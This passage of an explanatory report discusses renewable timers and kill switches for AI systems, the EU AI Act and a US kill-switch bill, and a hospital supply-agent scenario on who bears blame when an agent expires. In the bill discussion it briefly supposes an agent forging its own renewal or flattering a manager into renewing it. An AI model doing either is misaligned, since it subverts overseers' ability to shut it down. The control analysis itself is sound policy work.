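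The 80 per cent figure describes recorded incidents, not AI systems in general. The database collects things that went wrong, so it probably misses many stops that quietly prevented harm. The two models also agreed in only about 80 per cent of the incidents on what had stopped the system, and in about 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible.

The share of legal gaps is large partly because deepfakes and similar content were classed as legal gaps. A timer would seldom help with those, since a fake picture keeps spreading after the model that made it has stopped. Perez also didn't measure false stops, so the study doesn't show whether stopping by default would prevent more harm than it caused.

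### Whether stop by default would satisfy the law

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain binding stopping requirements. Only three of the seven, the European Union's AI Act and one law each from South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation rather than to a service or the sale of a product.

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some uses of AI in employment and education. The company that provides such a system must enable a human overseer to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must suspend it if the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed.

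These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that a regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation postponed the part of the Act that contains both articles. Another law firm, VdA, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

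A timer alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, because an overseer who noticed a fault would have to wait for the term to end. A dead-man switch that stopped the system seconds after the overseer let go would come much closer to satisfying it, and might count as a "similar procedure" if it left the system in a safe state. A timer could still be useful alongside a stop button. Perez quotes an explanatory passage of the Act that calls for built-in constraints the system can't override, and a timer beyond the system's control would be one.

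In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would let a public official order a stop. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer others an AI system built with more than $100 million worth of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would need to be able to do four things:

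- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use
- shut the system down

After certain serious incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Violating these emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day.

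Congress has not passed the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that it was with the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. Once new members take office on 3 January, the sponsors would have to introduce it again. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Republican like Moran, also favours requiring a kill switch.

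Stop by default would not meet the bill's requirements by itself, because a company must be able to act on an order and, if necessary, against a single account. But permissions that need frequent renewal could help the company comply, because it could stop renewing them and so shut down even copies it had lost contact with. A timer that deleted the model would not help, since the company has to preserve the weights.

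The bill's definition of an incident also shows that its drafters had shutdown by command in mind. One kind of incident is interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, but an agent on a timer receives no such instruction. The definition also mentions subverting a shutdown mechanism, so it would still cover an agent that forged its own renewal. It is less clear whether it would cover an agent that flattered a manager into renewing it.

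Perez would put a renewable timer on any emergency order to stop a system, so that the order lapsed after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. This would protect users from an order that officials had forgotten about, but it could also let a dangerous system run again if officials forgot to renew the order. Perez therefore wants each order to state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they have been met.

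### An agent that expires overnight

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order supplies. The agent's access expires at midnight unless a supply manager renews it each afternoon for another day. On Saturday the manager is in bed with a fever and doesn't renew it. The software emails a warning only to the manager, and the access ends two hours before the agent would have ordered saline. Nobody notices until Monday, when the hospital runs short and postpones eleven operations.

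The agent loses little, because the hospital restarts it on Monday with its records intact. The patients bear the loss, and telling them that nobody switched the agent off does not address that loss.

The manager was supposed to renew the agent, and so is the easiest person to blame. Perez cites a warning that the human in charge of an automated system can become a "liability sponge", taking the blame without having had control. The fever excuses the missed renewal, so the manager is responsible only for what was still possible, such as asking a colleague to take over on Friday if the illness had already begun.

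The hospital, as the operator, let one person's illness interrupt supplies it depended on. At the miss rate assumed earlier, the agent has about a 31 per cent chance of a false stop in a year, so the hospital should have planned for one, with a second renewer and a way to order saline without the agent. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* similarly advises companies to prepare for a supplier's AI model going offline.

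Perez would make such planning a legal duty. Hospitals would have to maintain a minimum level of essential services, such as patient triage, when an AI system stops. Perez finds no such duty in existing rules on continuity of service or in AI laws.

The company that designed the software chose to send the warning to one person and to let the agent stop during a weekend. It is partly responsible if it knew, or should have known, that hospitals would use the agent for urgent supplies. It has a better defence if the software asked for another contact and the hospital left the field blank, although it could have made the agent refuse to start without a second contact.

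On these facts, the hospital bears most of the responsibility, the software company some and the manager very little. Other facts would change that:

| What happened instead | Who is mainly responsible | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The manager was well, read the warning and forgot to renew | The manager and the hospital | Renewing was easy, but the hospital still relied on one person |
| The manager let the agent expire because it was ordering the wrong saline, and told nobody | The manager | Stopping the agent may have been right, but somebody then had to place the orders |
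| The manager renewed on time, but the software lost the renewal | The software company | The manager did the job; the hospital is still responsible for having no other way to order |
| A trained deputy answered the software's call, promised to renew and didn't | The deputy | The hospital had provided a second chance, and the deputy had accepted the task |

These are moral judgements, and a court would also look at the contract and local law. The hospital shouldn't count on Article 14 to settle the matter, because an agent that orders supplies may well not be high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, Perez notes, the AI Act requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on technical help but doesn't specify what they owe each other when a system has to stop. The hospital and the software company need to put those obligations in writing themselves.

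Sending the warning to everyone on duty may be less safe than naming a deputy, because a task that belongs to everyone can go undone. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and was caught in the steps, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, which any of them could have used. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

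The hospital also has to decide who may restart the agent. Perez found no law specifying who may authorise an AI system's return to service. A pharmacist who noticed on Sunday that the agent had stopped could have prevented the shortage, but only with permission to renew it. The hospital could let senior staff restart the agent for 12 hours and do the paperwork afterwards, much as Halperin's committee planned for emergency extensions on ventilators. The pharmacist would first need to check the log to confirm that nobody had refused the renewal, in case the manager had let the agent expire for a good reason.
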